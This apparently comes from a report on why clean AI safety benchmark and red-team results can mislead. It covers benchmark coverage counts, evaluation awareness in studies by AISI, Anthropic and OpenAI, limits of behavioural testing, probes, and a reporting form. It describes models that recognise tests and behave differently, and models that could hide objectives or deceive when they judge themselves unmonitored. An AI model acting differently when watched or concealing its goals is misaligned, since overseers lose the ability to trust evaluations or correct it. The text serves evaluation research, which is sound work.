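Kaur tried to measure how much tests differ from ordinary use by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This is partly intentional, since an adversarial suite should not look like everyday chat. The prompts may be closer to what real attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Similar wording also doesn't guarantee similar results, because a model may refuse a harmful request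 in one phrasing and comply after a simple rewording or translation.

### Which failures benchmarks look for

Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 safety benchmarks by whether developers were aware of a risk and how well they understood it:

| What the benchmark looks for | Benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| Known risks, with triggers set in advance | 170 |
| New examples of known risks | 33 |
| Problems documented in other research but rarely treated as safety risks | 5 |
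| Unforeseen risks | 2 |

The 33 benchmarks that look for new examples include some that automatically rewrite prompts until one makes the model fail. Five treat well-known weaknesses of machine learning as safety problems, such as worse performance on data unlike the training data. One of the two that look for unforeseen risks has several models interact, which can reveal behaviour, such as herding, that no model shows alone.

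The count makes coverage look slightly worse than it is. A fixed set of prompts is useful for comparing models because testers choose the triggers in advance, but they can hardly write a prompt for a failure that nobody has imagined. Human red teams, such as Microsoft's, look for some of these failures outside benchmarks. Testers can still list what they left out, but only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34 percent) include such a list. Without one, a buyer who reads a manipulation score may assume that it covers long conversations, teenage users or hidden prompt injections when it covers none of them.

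### Models that suspect a test

Even a test suite with the right requests can give misleading results if the model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

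The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A hypothetical manipulation suite shows how a rate like AISI's, which does not come from such a suite, could weaken a clean result. Suppose a model shows no manipulation in 500 test conversations, which gives an upper bound of 0.6 percent on its manipulation rate. If the model considered the possibility of a test in 480 of them, the other 20 alone give an upper bound of 14 percent. Even in some of those 20, the model may have suspected a test without writing so in its reasoning.

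The other 480 conversations still have some value, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 looked for signs inside the model that its awareness had affected a decision. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that 43 percent of transcripts showed such signs, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic reported neither the direction nor the size of the effect, so readers don't know whether to adjust the safety results up or down.

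OpenAI found one case in which models behaved worse, rather than better, when they were more likely to suspect a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test checked whether a model working on a task respects the warnings it comes across. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of cases in the test, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent in real use.

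The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain this. Models succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they thought the test was about resisting prompt injection, presumably because they took the warning for an attacker's instruction. Hsu and Arnesen also changed the prompts to check the cause. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong objective changed the results substantially in opposite directions.

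The study covered six models on one kind of task, and its test cases matched real ones only approximately. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them.

A model that treats a prompt as a test could appear more or less manipulative than it otherwise would, depending on the prompt. If it treats a lonely user's message as a manipulation test, it may carefully suggest calling a friend. If it treats the message as a test of warmth, it may offer to be the user's friend. Neither response is good evidence of what it would write to someone it treated as a real user.

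More realistic tests would help, but OpenAI expects newer models to recognise tests that older models mistook for real use. Even conversations copied from real use can reveal that they are tests if the simulated tools return inconsistent results. Testers also rely heavily on the model's written reasoning to find out whether it suspects a test. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

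### Claims that behaviour cannot settle

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests cannot verify some safety claims at all. They accept such tests as sufficient for showing that a model has a capability or for setting limits on bias and robustness, but not for showing that a model has no hidden objectives or does not deceive. A model that hides its objectives or its tendency to deceive during a test leaves the same record as a model that has neither.

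Kaur's formula leads to the same conclusion. If both models are certain to pass every test, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1, however many tests the model passes.

The argument is strongest for a model that hides the property perfectly. A model that revealed it in 1 percent of tests would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing 299 independent ones. Observation in ordinary use can also catch a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Seth and Sankarapu's conclusion therefore holds if the aim is to be certain that the property is absent, but passing behavioural tests can still make it less likely that a model has the property and hides it imperfectly.

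A clean red-team result supports some claims much better than others. Testers can use it to show that an assistant invents guarantees in fewer than 2 percent of its answers to ordinary questions. The claim that the assistant would never covertly steer a customer is much harder to support, because it covers every situation, including those that the model classifies, with high confidence, as unmonitored.

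Seth and Sankarapu want testers to look inside the model as well. One method uses probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They cite an experiment in which probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones. But if one response in 1,000 were deceptive, only about 9 percent of flagged responses would actually be deceptive. Outside testers also rarely have the access probes require, and Seth and Sankarapu concede that research on models' internal workings is not yet mature enough to close the gap.

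### What to disclose for each category

Testers could easily publish much of the information needed to interpret a clean score. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Kaur looked at nine safety documents published by AI developers and found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of both failures and tests.

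Kaur proposes a reporting form for each category. The next table adapts that form by adding entries for the judge, the setting and test awareness. It is filled in for the shop's spam score of 100. All details except the 10 clean prompts are invented for illustration.

| Item | Entry for the shop's spam category |
| --- | --- |
| Failure tested | Writing deceptive bulk messages at a user's request |
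| Unit of testing | One prompt with one response |
| Tests and failures | 10 tests, 0 failures |
| Prompt families | 2 templates with 5 versions each |
| 95% upper bound | 26% if the prompts are independent, 78% if only the template matters |
| Judge | A language model; people also read all 10 responses |
| Known weak model | The same prompts drew spam from it in 9 of 10 cases |
| Setting | English, single prompts, the shop's system prompt, no tools |
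| Left out | Other languages, longer conversations, requests that hide their purpose |
| Signs of test awareness | The model mentioned a possible test in 3 of 10 cases |
| Supported claim | The model usually refuses openly deceptive requests of these two types |

A buyer who saw only the score could not tell how narrow that last claim is. Kaur also recommends setting the categories, the failure rates of interest and the pass criteria before testing, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

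When a failure may be too rare for any feasible benchmark to catch, Kaur wants the form to state that a clean result cannot certify the category and to name the evidence the developer relies on instead. Alongside its fixed tests, OpenAI gathers such evidence by monitoring real use and by giving AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for misbehaviour, changing the task after each attempt. When a search finds a failure the fixed tests missed, OpenAI turns it into a new fixed test.
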